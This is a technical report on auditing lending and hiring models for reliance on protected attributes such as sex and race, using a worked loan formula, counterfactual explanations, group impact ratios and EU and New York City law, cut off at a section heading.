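# Methods for auditing a model's reliance on features that should not affect its decisions

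## What it means for a decision to depend on a feature

Auditing a model for reliance on a feature means testing whether the model's output changes when that feature changes. Lenders, employers and public agencies use statistical models to make or inform decisions about who gets a loan or an interview. Some features, such as an applicant's race or religion, should not affect these decisions. A model can use a feature in several ways, and evidence that rules out one of them may not rule out the others.

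Most of these models take a list of a case's *features*, such as income, years in work and postcode, and compute a number called the *score*. A rule then approves the case if the score is at or above a fixed *threshold* and refuses it otherwise. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. If a case is far from the boundary, its score can change a lot without changing the decision.

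A *protected attribute* is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law forbids lenders or employers from using as a basis for certain decisions. A *proxy* is a feature that looks harmless but carries information about a protected attribute. For example, a person's postcode predicts their race fairly well in a segregated city.

Someone who calls sex "irrelevant" to a loan usually means that it ought not to count, but an engineer may mean that changing it does not change the model's output. This report uses a separate term for each sense. An *inadmissible* feature is one that ought not to affect the decision, by law, policy or ethics. An *irrelevant* feature is one that makes no difference to the model's output. Testing a model cannot establish that a feature is inadmissible, and an inadmissible feature may still affect the output. The audit therefore tests whether an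 inadmissible feature is irrelevant. If it is not, the model *relies* on it, meaning that changing the feature's value while holding the other inputs fixed changes the output for at least some cases.

### A loan model and three applicants

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 60:

score = income in thousands of dollars + 3 if in the majority group + 3 if a man

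The formula is invented and crude, but we know the right answer in advance, so we can see which tests find it. In effect, the lender sets income thresholds that vary by group: $54,000 for majority men, $57,000 for majority women and minority men, and $60,000 for minority women.

Three minority women apply to a lender, which refuses all three. P earns $58,000, Q earns $55,000 and R earns $40,000. The table shows each woman's actual score and decision, and what they would be if her group, her sex or both were changed but her income stayed the same.

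| Applicant | As she is | Group changed | Sex changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (income 58) | 58, refused | 61, approved | 61, approved | 64, approved |
| Q (income 55) | 55, refused | 58, refused | 58, refused | 61, approved |
| R (income 40) | 40, refused | 43, refused | 43, refused | 46, refused |

### What exactly the audit claims

R's sex did not affect her refusal, since a minority man on her income would score 43 and also be refused. The lender's model does rely on sex, however, because changing P's sex turns a refusal into an approval. Let D(x, a) be the decision on a person whose audited feature has the value a and whose other inputs are x. The claim about R concerns a single x, whereas the model relies on the feature if D(x, a) and D(x, a′) differ for at least one x and one pair of values. Showing that the model does not rely on the feature requires showing that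 the decisions agree for every x and every pair, so one applicant like P is enough to prove reliance, but a thousand like R would not rule it out.

A claim of intermediate scope covers only the people who actually applied. Changing sex alone flips the decision only for minority applicants who earn at least 57 and less than 60, and for majority applicants who earn at least 54 and less than 57. If a lender had no applicants in those bands all year, its model would still rely on sex, but sex would have changed none of that year's decisions. An auditor who samples only those past applications would find no flips and should report only that result.

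R's case also separates the decision from the score. Even with both features changed she reaches only 46, so group and sex together cannot alter her refusal. Yet her score is six points lower than that of a majority man with the same income. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a procedure that records both facts. For each job candidate x, the auditor sets the protected attributes and their close proxies to the values of the advantaged group, which gives an altered candidate x′, and scores the candidate again. The shift is

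Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)

and the procedure flags the decision if x and x′ fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In the loan model, with a majority man as the baseline, the shift is −6 for P, Q and R alike, and the flag goes up for P and Q only.

Barach reports that an earlier version instead used the share of each score that came from protected features. This ratio identified the decisions that really flipped with an area under the ROC curve of 0.265, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The size of the shift scored 0.963 on the same data. Barach attributes the ratio's poor result to its ignoring each candidate's distance from the threshold. That seems right, but the size of the shift ignores this distance too. In the example of the three women, only the comparison with the threshold distinguishes R from the others.

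R still has grounds for complaint, because companies other than the lender may use her score. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in making or ending a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Suppose the lender sells its scores to a telephone company that requires a score of at least 45. R scores 40 and is refused a contract, while a majority man with the same income scores 46 and gets one. An audit confined to the lender's own decisions about people with R's income would have found no effect.

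Q is still refused if an auditor changes only her group or only her sex, but she is approved if both change. Her refusal therefore depends on these features, even though testing each one separately does not show it. The same happens among approved applicants, where a majority man who earns $58,000 keeps his loan if either feature changes alone and loses it if both do. Testing features one at a time is tempting because ten inadmissible features need only ten tests, while testing every set of them would take 1,023. A joint test such as Barach's detects Q's dependence on these features, but on its own it does not show that P needed only one change and Q needed two.

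The example so far concerns direct use, in which the protected attribute is itself an input. Suppose the lender deletes group from the formula and instead gives the three points to anyone with an address in certain districts, where nearly everybody belongs to the majority. P lives elsewhere, so her score is still 58. Changing her group but not her address would leave it at 58, so by the definition above the model relies on district and no longer on group. A finding of "no direct reliance on group" would be accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the formula no longer favors the majority. Barach's procedure tests proxies such as district only if the auditor lists them among the features to change, a limit that the paper acknowledges.

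### Why a gap between groups does not settle the matter

Many people would start by comparing approval rates. The usual summary is the *impact ratio*, or disparate impact ratio, which is the share of the disadvantaged group that gets the favourable decision divided by the share of the advantaged group that does. A ratio below 0.80 fails the four-fifths rule, which Barach describes as the dominant American test for adverse impact.

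A low impact ratio can arise without any reliance on the protected attribute. Barach uses a standard set of American census records in which 30.4 percent of the men and 10.9 percent of the women have incomes above $50,000. A lender that approved everyone above that income, and considered nothing else, would have an impact ratio of 0.36. Its decisions would not depend on sex in the sense used here, because changing a person's sex but not their income would never change the outcome. The rule might still be unlawful or unfair, since disparate impact law also covers rules that never mention the protected attribute, but that is a separate complaint that needs separate evidence.

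A model can also rely on a feature without producing a gap in approval rates. Suppose two majority men with incomes of $50,000 and $56,000 apply to the lender, along with two minority women with incomes of $56,000 and $62,000. The men score 56 and 62, and so do the women. The lender approves one man and one woman, for an impact ratio of 1. But it has approved a man and refused a woman who both earn $56,000, solely because of the six points added to his score. A lender could even use group membership to equalize approval rates, by adding points for the group with lower incomes until the rates match.

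Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe a related case in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications. A model approves two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Popoola and Sheppard call this procedural bias. In the terms used here, the model's reliance on the protected group appears in the score, or in how the model builds it, but has not yet changed any decision.

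In the loan model, the gap between the average score of majority men and that of minority women equals the gap between their average incomes plus 6. An observer who sees only the total cannot recover the two parts. If the women earn $6,000 more on average, for example, the total is zero. Barach shows more generally that when scores are weighted sums of features, the difference between the groups' average shifts equals the protected features' contribution to the gap in scores. Barach then calls the shift and the group metric "two views of the same quantity". That goes too far, because the other features also contribute to the gap, as Barach's own results show. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but not to legal parity, and Barach attributes the remaining shortfall to merit features that correlate with the protected ones.

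An auditor might want groups to have equal approval rates, equal approval rates among people who would repay, or the same chance of repayment at a given score. Each criterion gives a different gap to measure. Popoola and Sheppard recall the known result that standard criteria of these kinds cannot all hold at once when the underlying rates differ between groups. Almost any model will then show some gap, whether or not it relies on the attribute. A gap is a good reason to look for reliance, and it may matter legally in its own right.

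### Who asks for the evidence

In the European Union, the demand comes partly from people who want to challenge a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. For the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article also prohibits, with limited exceptions, basing such decisions on "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin and religion. These categories don't include sex, so a case against the lender's three points for men would have to rest on other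 law.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, hold that contesting a decision requires information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that it be revoked. They distinguish this from justifying a model, which concerns its use on everybody and which they regard as work for experts. The loan model illustrates the difference. P can say that it would have approved her had she been a man, but R cannot, even though the model that refused her is just as hard to justify.

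The Court of Justice of the EU considered what a company must tell someone in P's position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, although the information the credit company gave her suggested that her standing was very good. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the credit company should disclose the data behind each factor (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. With that information, she could have drawn up her own version of the table above.

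The Court of Justice of the EU instead recognised a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", clear enough for the person to understand which of her data the company used. A complex formula alone is not enough. The national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This could be read to cover variation in every item used, including sex, but a narrower reading would let the lender tell P only that $2,000 more income would have brought approval. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the material to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the individual may see. According to the Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

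In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that could change Article 22, as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, kept the prohibition and made clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The member states settled their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but none of it is law, as Rijo (2026) notes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. By late November the European Parliament still had no position, and the responsible commissioner hoped for one in the first quarter of 2027,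 Duball (2026) reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. The existing text applies until the Parliament and the Council agree.

New York City requires a different kind of evidence, about groups rather than individual decisions. Mayuga (2025), the head of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, told the city council that the law forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit. According to Barach, the audits have to report selection rates and impact ratios, which describe groups, although Barach lists the law among those that demand evidence about individual decisions.

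The law has been in effect since July 2023, and Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers who reviewed it in August 2026, still count it among the rules that employers must meet. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Firmer enforcement should mean more published impact ratios, but an employer whose software gave every man three extra points could still publish a ratio of 1 with the right mix of applicants.

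## What a counterfactual explanation reveals about reliance

A lender that tells P she would have been approved with $2,000 more income gives her a *counterfactual explanation*. It describes a changed version of her application, usually the closest one found, that would have received a different decision. Its main purpose is to help P, but an auditor can also use it as evidence about the model, and sometimes a single explanation is enough to prove that the model relies on a feature.

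### Why this decision rather than that one

Someone who asks why a lender refused them usually wants to know why it refused rather than approved them. Philosophers call the answer a *contrastive* explanation. It only has to identify a difference between the actual case and one with the other outcome, and it can leave out everything the two share. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe counterfactuals as answers to "why not" questions.

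According to *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023), Martens and Provost introduced the method to machine learning in 2014. They removed words from web pages to find which ones made a classifier label a page as adult content. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell generalized the method to include numerical features such as income. Their explanations state which values certain variables had, and what the score would have been if those variables had taken other values "and all other variables had remained constant". These explanations are useful to an auditor because the definition of reliance contains the same condition.

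Greene and colleagues stress that a counterfactual explains a decision, while popular feature-importance methods explain a score. In their hiring example, adding Python to a CV would get the applicant an interview, even though several other features rank higher in importance.

### The search for the closest case

To explain the decision on an applicant x, Wachter and colleagues leave the trained model f as it is and search for an altered applicant x′ that minimizes

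λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the target score, such as the lender's 60, and the first term measures how far the altered applicant's score is from it. The second term, d, measures how much the applicant has changed. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. If λ is small, the total is smallest when the applicant barely changes and the score misses the target, so the procedure repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to y′. The search can also stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

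For the distance they suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by the feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, or the median distance between people's values and the median value. If it is $10,000 for income, a $2,000 raise counts as a change of 0.2. Summing absolute rather than squared changes tends to produce solutions that change only a few features, which makes them easier to explain. A yes-or-no feature such as sex needs a different scale, because its median absolute deviation is zero unless the two values are equally common. The choice of that scale largely determines whether the explanation P receives mentions her income or her sex.

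Wachter and colleagues tried the search on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. For each of five students, they looked for the change that would produce an average prediction. The data coded white students as 0 and Black students as 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4 for race. They therefore ran it twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer solution. With the distance given above, only the LSAT score changed for the three white students, but race also changed for both Black students. One of them, who had scored 28 on the exam, would have received an average prediction if they had scored 33.5 and been white.

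### What one counterfactual proves

Suppose the search for P returns an applicant who differs from her only in belonging to the majority group. This applicant scores 61 instead of P's 58, which is enough for approval, so the model relies on group, at least in P's case. The auditor can establish this without seeing the formula or knowing what kind of model it is. This does not settle whether the lender broke the law because, as Wachter and colleagues note, there may be a justification for using a protected attribute.

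If several features change at once, the inference takes another step. Q wins approval if her group and sex both change, but not if only one does. Greene and colleagues call such a counterfactual *irreducible*, because no smaller part of the change would alter the decision. An irreducible counterfactual proves reliance on every feature it changes. For example, the altered version of Q is a majority man who earns $55,000 and scores 61. If only his sex is changed back, he becomes a majority woman who scores 58, and the lender refuses her. These two applicants differ only in sex and get different decisions, which proves reliance on sex in their case but not in Q's.

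Under the distance above, the closest counterfactual is always irreducible, because if part of the change had been enough, that smaller change would have been closer. The Black students' counterfactuals are therefore evidence that the model relies on race, even though their exam scores changed too. A real search may miss the closest counterfactual, so an auditor should change each feature back in turn and score the case again.

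Features with more than two values need extra care. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish *sufficient* reasons, which are sets of new values that would change the decision, from *necessary* ones, which are parts of the application whose absence would guarantee a different decision. They find that nearly all existing methods produce a single type of sufficient reason. Suppose a lender's model refuses a Muslim applicant whom it would have approved as a Catholic. The model therefore relies on religion, but it might also have refused her as a Hindu or an atheist. An auditor who wants to report that she lost the loan because she is a Muslim has to try the other values.

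A feature's absence from a counterfactual proves much less than its presence. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. The counterfactuals did not change race for any of the white students, yet the same network, which relied on race, made all five predictions.

An auditor can also choose the change in advance instead of searching for one. Barach's procedure does this, and it raised one rejected candidate's score from 28.1 to 66.3, enough for the candidate to advance. That result proves that the model relies on at least one of the changed features.

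### One query for a linear model

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) work out how many queries an auditor can save by getting explanations along with decisions in *XAudit*. In their setting, a model holder keeps the model secret, but the auditor knows its type, such as linear. The auditor submits one input at a time, and the holder returns the decision and an explanation of an agreed kind. After each answer, the auditor either submits another input or announces whether the model is sensitive to the feature of interest, which here means that it relies on the feature.

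Two inputs that differ only in the audited feature form a *pair*, and the pair is *responsive* if the model gives them different decisions. The *feature-sensitivity score* is the probability that a randomly drawn pair is responsive. If incomes in the loan model were spread evenly between zero and $100,000, the score for sex would be 0.03, because in either group sex changes the decision only within a band $3,000 wide. A successful auditor must always report no reliance if the score is zero, and must report reliance with high probability if the score is above a chosen level ε. Either report is acceptable for scores in between. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs until one is responsive, which takes many queries if ε is small.

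For a linear model, a single closest counterfactual shows which features the model relies on. Yadav and colleagues measure closeness by ordinary straight-line distance. The shortest path from a point to a flat boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight, and only features with a weight of zero stay the same.

In the loan model, the weights are 1 for income, 3 for group and 3 for sex. Q scores 55 and needs five more points. Moving her by t times (1, 3, 3) raises her score by t × (1² + 3² + 3²), or 19t, so t must be 5/19. The closest point on the boundary is

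(55, 0, 0) + 5/19 × (1, 3, 3) ≈ (55.26, 0.79, 0.79)

where the first number is income in thousands of dollars, and a 1 in the other places stands for the majority group and for a man. Group and sex both move, so the auditor can answer yes for each of them with certainty. If the lender also recorded applicants' shoe size but gave it no weight, shoe size would not move, and in this setting that would prove that the model does not rely on it.

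This counterfactual gives Q another $263 of income and moves her 79 percent of the way to being a man and to belonging to the majority. No such person could exist, so Q cannot act on it. But if the lender reported only counterfactuals that describe possible people, the amount each feature moves would no longer correspond to its weight in the model, and the proof depends on that correspondence. The proof also fails if the model is not linear.

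The lender may also object, because the answer reveals its formula. The boundary passes through the second point at a right angle to the line from Q, so an auditor who knows both points can reproduce every decision the lender makes. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this conflict with confidentiality and suggest cryptographic proofs as a way around it.

The model holder may also be dishonest. If all the answers come from a different model, the auditor cannot detect it. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can submit the supposed counterfactual to check that the decision differs, and then sample points closer to the original. Any closer point with a different decision shows that the explanation is wrong. Selective reporting can be harder to catch. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which ten explanations in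 a row fit the provider's stated method, although the provider had switched methods to avoid certain features.

Other kinds of explanation help less. An *anchor* is a box of feature values around an applicant within which the model always, or nearly always, makes the same decision. For R it could be "income from $30,000 to $50,000, either group, either sex". An auditor can learn from this box that sex makes no difference to people inside it, but nothing about people near the threshold. Yadav and colleagues show that, in the worst case, anchors add no information beyond the decisions. Their bound on the number of queries then grows roughly as d · log(1/ε), where d is the number of features, about the same as for learning a linear model without explanations. More typical anchors did better in their experiments. On the Adult census dataset, which Barach also used, anchors more than halved the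 number of queries needed to estimate the weights to a given accuracy.

A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of tests, and the natural explanation of a decision is the path the applicant takes through the tree. The auditor in *XAudit* reports that the tree relies on the feature of interest as soon as a path includes a test on it, and otherwise alters the applicant to reach a new branch. At worst the auditor must explore the whole tree, but the average was far lower. For an Adult tree with 1,158 nodes, it needed about 10 queries, against 160 for random testing. For a tree with 1,030 nodes that predicted credit default, it needed 54, against 905 for random testing. But a test on sex is weaker evidence of reliance than a changed decision, because a tree can separate men from women and then refuse both. The auditor should confirm the finding by submitting two applicants who differ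 only in sex.

### Counting features across many explanations

Wachter and colleagues expected large-scale statistics to be better than explanations of individual decisions at uncovering systematic bias. In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) combine the two by collecting counterfactuals for many people. They trained a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees, on each of five public datasets. For each unfavorable prediction in the test data, they checked whether changing only the sensitive attribute would reverse it. They call such a reversal *explicit bias*.

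| Dataset | Favorable prediction | Reversals in the protected group | Reversals in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 13 women | 1 man |
| Catalonia Juvenile | No reoffending | 7 foreigners | 0 locals |
| Crime and Communities | Not a violent community | 0 | 0 |
| Student Performance | Above-average grade | 0 girls | 3 boys |
| Law Admission | Passing the bar exam | 45 non-white people | 3 white people |

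Each reversal proves that the model relies on the attribute. In the law data, reversals occur in both directions, which a linear model could not produce. But the totals are a poor measure of how many decisions depend on the attribute, because Goethals and colleagues examined only unfavorable predictions. The table omits, for example, a man who gets a favorable prediction only because he is a man. The zeros for the crime data are also weak evidence against reliance, since the model predicted violence for only about 4.5 percent of Black communities and for none of the others.

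The second part of the method looks for features that disadvantage a group after the sensitive attribute is gone. Goethals and colleagues remove the attribute, retrain the model and take each remaining feature j in turn. They change that feature alone to a range of common values and record the share of refused people in each group for whom at least one value reverses the decision. The PreCoF score is the difference between the two shares:

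PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, other group)

In one toy example, a model fails every student who attends School 2 or has a low IQ. It fails four girls, all of whom would pass if their school were changed, and three boys, only one of whom would. The score for school is the difference between these fractions, 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. Hobby is the feature most closely correlated with gender, but it scores zero because the model does not use it.

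Marital status had the highest score on the Adult data. On the Catalan data, the highest score was for national group, an obvious proxy for being a foreigner. Removing national group as well reduced the gap between locals and foreigners in favorable predictions from 11.9 percentage points to 1.0, and accuracy fell from 72.4 to 70.8 percent. In the student data, the two kinds of bias worked in opposite directions. The model with access to gender penalized some boys for being boys, but girls more often attended the school with lower grades. Removing gender widened the gap against girls from 4.3 points to 11.5.

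Goethals and colleagues test every feature instead of searching for the closest counterfactual, because a developer who can choose among many valid explanations could hide the bias. They also allow changes that nobody could make, such as to a person's race, since they aim to expose discrimination rather than give advice. Because the check is so thorough, it covers only one feature at a time, but they suggest testing combinations of sensitive attributes, which would catch a case like Q's.

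The PreCoF score also depends on how close each group's rejected members are to the decision boundary. In the law data, nearly every feature appeared more often in the explanations for white people, because the white people the model rejected were closer to passing. Although a high score shows that the model relies on the feature, a low or negative score may only mean that the protected group's rejected members need more than one change to be accepted.

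*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) applies a related idea to credit decisions. It matches applicants from different groups on merit and checks whether their explanations are consistent. An inconsistency is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not prove reliance on group membership, because the matched applicants may still differ in other ways.

### Comparing how far each group must move

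Other audits measure the size of the changes. A group's *burden* is usually the average distance between its refused members and their counterfactuals. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that the auditor can include everyone who was refused or only those refused by mistake, depending on the kind of unfairness at issue.

Comparing burdens can make the favored group look disadvantaged. Suppose only income may change in the loan model. P, Q and R then need raises of $2,000, $5,000 and $20,000, an average of $9,000. Three majority men with the same incomes would score 64, 61 and 46. The lender would approve the first two, and the third would need a raise of $14,000. The men's burden is higher even though the formula gives each of them six extra points, because those points get the two men closest to the cutoff approved, and the average covers only rejected applicants.

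Goethals and colleagues describe CERTIFAI, a tool that also makes a comparison within a single case. It checks whether a person's closest counterfactual gets closer if the sensitive attributes are allowed to change. R needs $20,000 more as a woman but only $17,000 more as a man. If changing sex adds little enough to the distance, the counterfactual that changes her sex and adds $17,000 is closer than the one that adds $20,000, which proves that the model relies on sex. The test works for R even though changing her sex alone would not get her the loan.

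Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2025), in *FACEGroup*, look for a small set of counterfactuals that can serve a whole group. They connect real cases in the data by small, feasible steps, which cannot lower a person's age or change their race. A counterfactual covers a person only if a chain of these steps leads from the person to it. Excluding people with no feasible counterfactual, they compute k₀, the smallest number of counterfactuals that covers everyone else, and d₀, the smallest maximum distance at which everyone else is covered.

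On the Adult data, men needed 12 counterfactuals (k₀) and a distance (d₀) of 1.04, while women needed 9 and 0.93. Within each sex, the Black subgroup had the highest values on both measures. The gap between men and women does not show that the model favors women, because d₀ depends on the person who is hardest to reach and k₀ can rise simply because a group is more varied. Fragkathoulas and colleagues interpret the men's result as an effect of this variety. The subgroups with the highest values were also the largest. Race cannot change in this system, so no counterfactual can directly reveal reliance on it. The method also records how often counterfactuals change each feature. They changed relationship status often for women and rarely for men, which fits the PreCoF results on the same data.

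*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) reviews several audits of this type. One of them, FACTS, compares groups by the share of members who can reach a favorable decision and by the number of effective options open to them. The paper uses the same measures to train an explainer that gives each group equally effective and varied counterfactuals. If a lender adopted such an explainer, similar explanations for men and women could reflect the explainer's training. An auditor would then have to generate counterfactuals independently to learn anything about the model.

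## Why counterfactual explanations miss features that should not matter

The lender can truthfully tell P that she would have got the loan with $2,000 more income. It is just as true that she would have got it if she were a man or a member of the majority, but she is unlikely to be told either, for six reasons. Some come from how the search for a counterfactual works, and others from who controls the search or from the model itself, so fixing one leaves the rest in place.

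### The closest change need not involve sex

A search for the smallest change to P's application that would reverse the decision returns only that change. A raise, a change of group or a change of sex would each reverse it alone. Which of these is smallest depends on the scale the lender uses to measure changes.

Suppose $10,000 of income counts as one unit of distance, and the lender counts a change of group or of sex as 0.25 units each. P's $2,000 raise then counts as 0.2, so the search returns the raise and leaves out her sex. R's closest counterfactual does include sex. As a majority man she would need a raise of only $14,000, for a total distance of 0.25 + 0.25 + 1.4 = 1.9, while a $20,000 raise alone counts as 2.0. So the explanation omits sex for P, even though she would have got the loan as a man, and includes it for R, even though changing her sex alone would not have got her the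 loan.

Scaling each feature by its spread makes the comparison depend on the lender's own data. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) calls this somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. A year in the job might count as much as $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at a competitor, so the two could explain the same refusal differently. In the loan model, suppose a second lender uses the same formula but its applicants' incomes vary half as much, so that $5,000 counts as one unit. P's raise now counts as 0.4 units, and the closest counterfactual changes her group or her sex instead of her income.

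Wachter and colleagues saw how much the scale matters in their law school experiment. They used the same network to compare two searches for a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled squared distances and race held to a whole value, the search raised the grade average to 8.4, far outside the normal range, and the exam score only to 20.6. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the search raised the grade average to 2.9 and the exam score to 34.1.

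Even if P follows the advice, the six points stay in the formula. Barocas and colleagues add that counterfactual methods usually assume a yes-or-no outcome, although lenders also set interest rates. If this lender's rate depends on the score, P will pay more at $60,000 than a majority man with the same income, who scores 66. She could not learn this from the explanation she received.

### Short explanations leave most features out

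Besides keeping the overall change small, many methods also try to change few features, a preference called *sparsity*. Sparsity is useful because a model may use a very large number of features, and an explanation that changed all of them would overwhelm the reader. But if the search minimizes the number of changed features first, Q and R will never learn anything about group or sex, because income is the only feature that can get either of them over the threshold by itself. P has three explanations that change the same number of features and might receive any of them.

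*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) compared ten counterfactual methods on 40 datasets. The sparsest method changed about 15 percent of the features on average, and the least sparse about 74 percent. A typical explanation from the sparsest method therefore gives an auditor no information about roughly 85 percent of the features the model could be using.

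American credit law also favors short explanations. Lenders who refuse an applicant must state the specific reasons, in practice no more than four. Barocas and colleagues group these "principal reasons" with counterfactuals because both highlight a few features and omit the rest. But the two can highlight different features. The official guidance suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose most of those people are men from the majority group who earn about $55,000. P earns more than that and falls short only on group and sex, the two factors that the counterfactual about her income leaves out.

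That helps an auditor, but the advantage is easily lost. Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use this method. A notice also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even if she cannot tell whether hers was too long or too short.

### Useful advice excludes what nobody can change

Many counterfactual methods search only among features that a person can act on. A rejected job applicant can do nothing with the information that she would have got an interview had she been three years younger. Designers therefore hold age, race and sex fixed, as Fragkathoulas and colleagues do with race in the group method described earlier. Most inadmissible features are also hard for people to change, so this rule excludes many of the features an auditor is looking for.

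In the loan model, when group and sex are held fixed, the explanations for P, Q and R list only the raises they need. These raises would be the same if the formula gave men 30 points instead of three, because the women's own scores would not change. An auditor could collect the explanations for every minority woman the lender had ever refused and still not learn whether the bonus existed or how large it was.

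Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations might hide that a decision depended largely on race, and might lead people to believe that the outcome was under their control. They also doubt that counterfactuals are always good advice. Someone who changes jobs for a higher salary, for example, resets their length of employment, which may be another feature in the model. The explanation assumes that everything else stays fixed, but often it does not. A counterfactual can therefore be poor guidance for P even when it is sound evidence about the lender.

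Huang and Grote trace the difficulty to people often expecting one explanation to support both *recourse* and *contestability*. Recourse means helping someone get a better decision in the future. It accepts the model as it is and assumes that the company and the applicant are cooperating. Contestability concerns challenging a decision already made, which makes the two sides adversaries because the company may prefer that nobody find the error. Recourse needs features that the person can change, while contesting a decision as discriminatory usually needs features that she can't. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes.

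### Whoever gives the explanation can choose among many

Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, a rejected job applicant. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, which is the smallest sufficient change by the employer's measure. He would also have got it if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji may rely on the second counterfactual even though it is not the smallest change, because what counts as smallest is open to dispute. In their view, a counterfactual supports a challenge if the feature it changes is inadmissible and the decision's dependence on that feature is robust enough to trigger a review, even if that is not enough to overturn the decision by itself.

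However, the employer decides which counterfactual to show Kenji, and he cannot rely on one he never sees. To measure how much freedom this gives a company, Brughmans and colleagues explained 200 cases from each dataset, for two kinds of model. On average, about 99.6 percent of features were left out by at least one of the ten methods. A company that could pick its method case by case could therefore avoid mentioning almost any feature.

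Part of that figure is expected, since any method can easily leave out a feature that the model ignores. But more than 60 percent of the features appeared in at least one of the ten methods' explanations, and nearly all of these were missing from at least one other method's explanation. In one case from the Adult census data, the model predicted that a 26-year-old woman earned less than $50,000. Six methods returned a counterfactual that changed her race or sex, three changed neither, and one found no counterfactual. Two of the three that changed neither altered only her capital gains. A company could easily leave race and sex out of its explanation by choosing one of these three methods. The example does not show that the model relied on race or sex, because the six counterfactuals that changed them changed several features at once.

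*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that the trend toward actionable explanations invites abuse. Huang and Grote summarize explanation hacking as decision makers choosing, from the available counterfactuals, the ones that serve their own interests. This is hard to catch because the explanations the company gives are true. An applicant who is told she would get the loan if she earned $2,000 more will get it if she does.

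Brughmans and colleagues point out that a company can keep the same method and adjust its settings or, if the method involves chance, rerun it until a convenient result appears. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that a model's owner can also make the search itself mislead an auditor.

Barocas and colleagues want companies to disclose, at a minimum, how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients. Disclosure would make it harder for companies to switch methods quietly, but it would not help P if the disclosed method never changes the value for sex.

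Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that explanations should aim at understanding instead of recourse. Huang and Grote doubt that this is enough for someone who wants to contest a decision. They argue that a person should have grounds to contest a rejection if they would have succeeded with a different race and everything else the same, even if race was not the main reason. The loan model supports their argument, because an explanation of the main influence on P's score could reasonably cover only income, which supplied all 58 of her points. An explanation of the whole formula would include the three points for men, but few companies would give one, and few real models are simple enough for a customer to follow.

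### Some features matter only together

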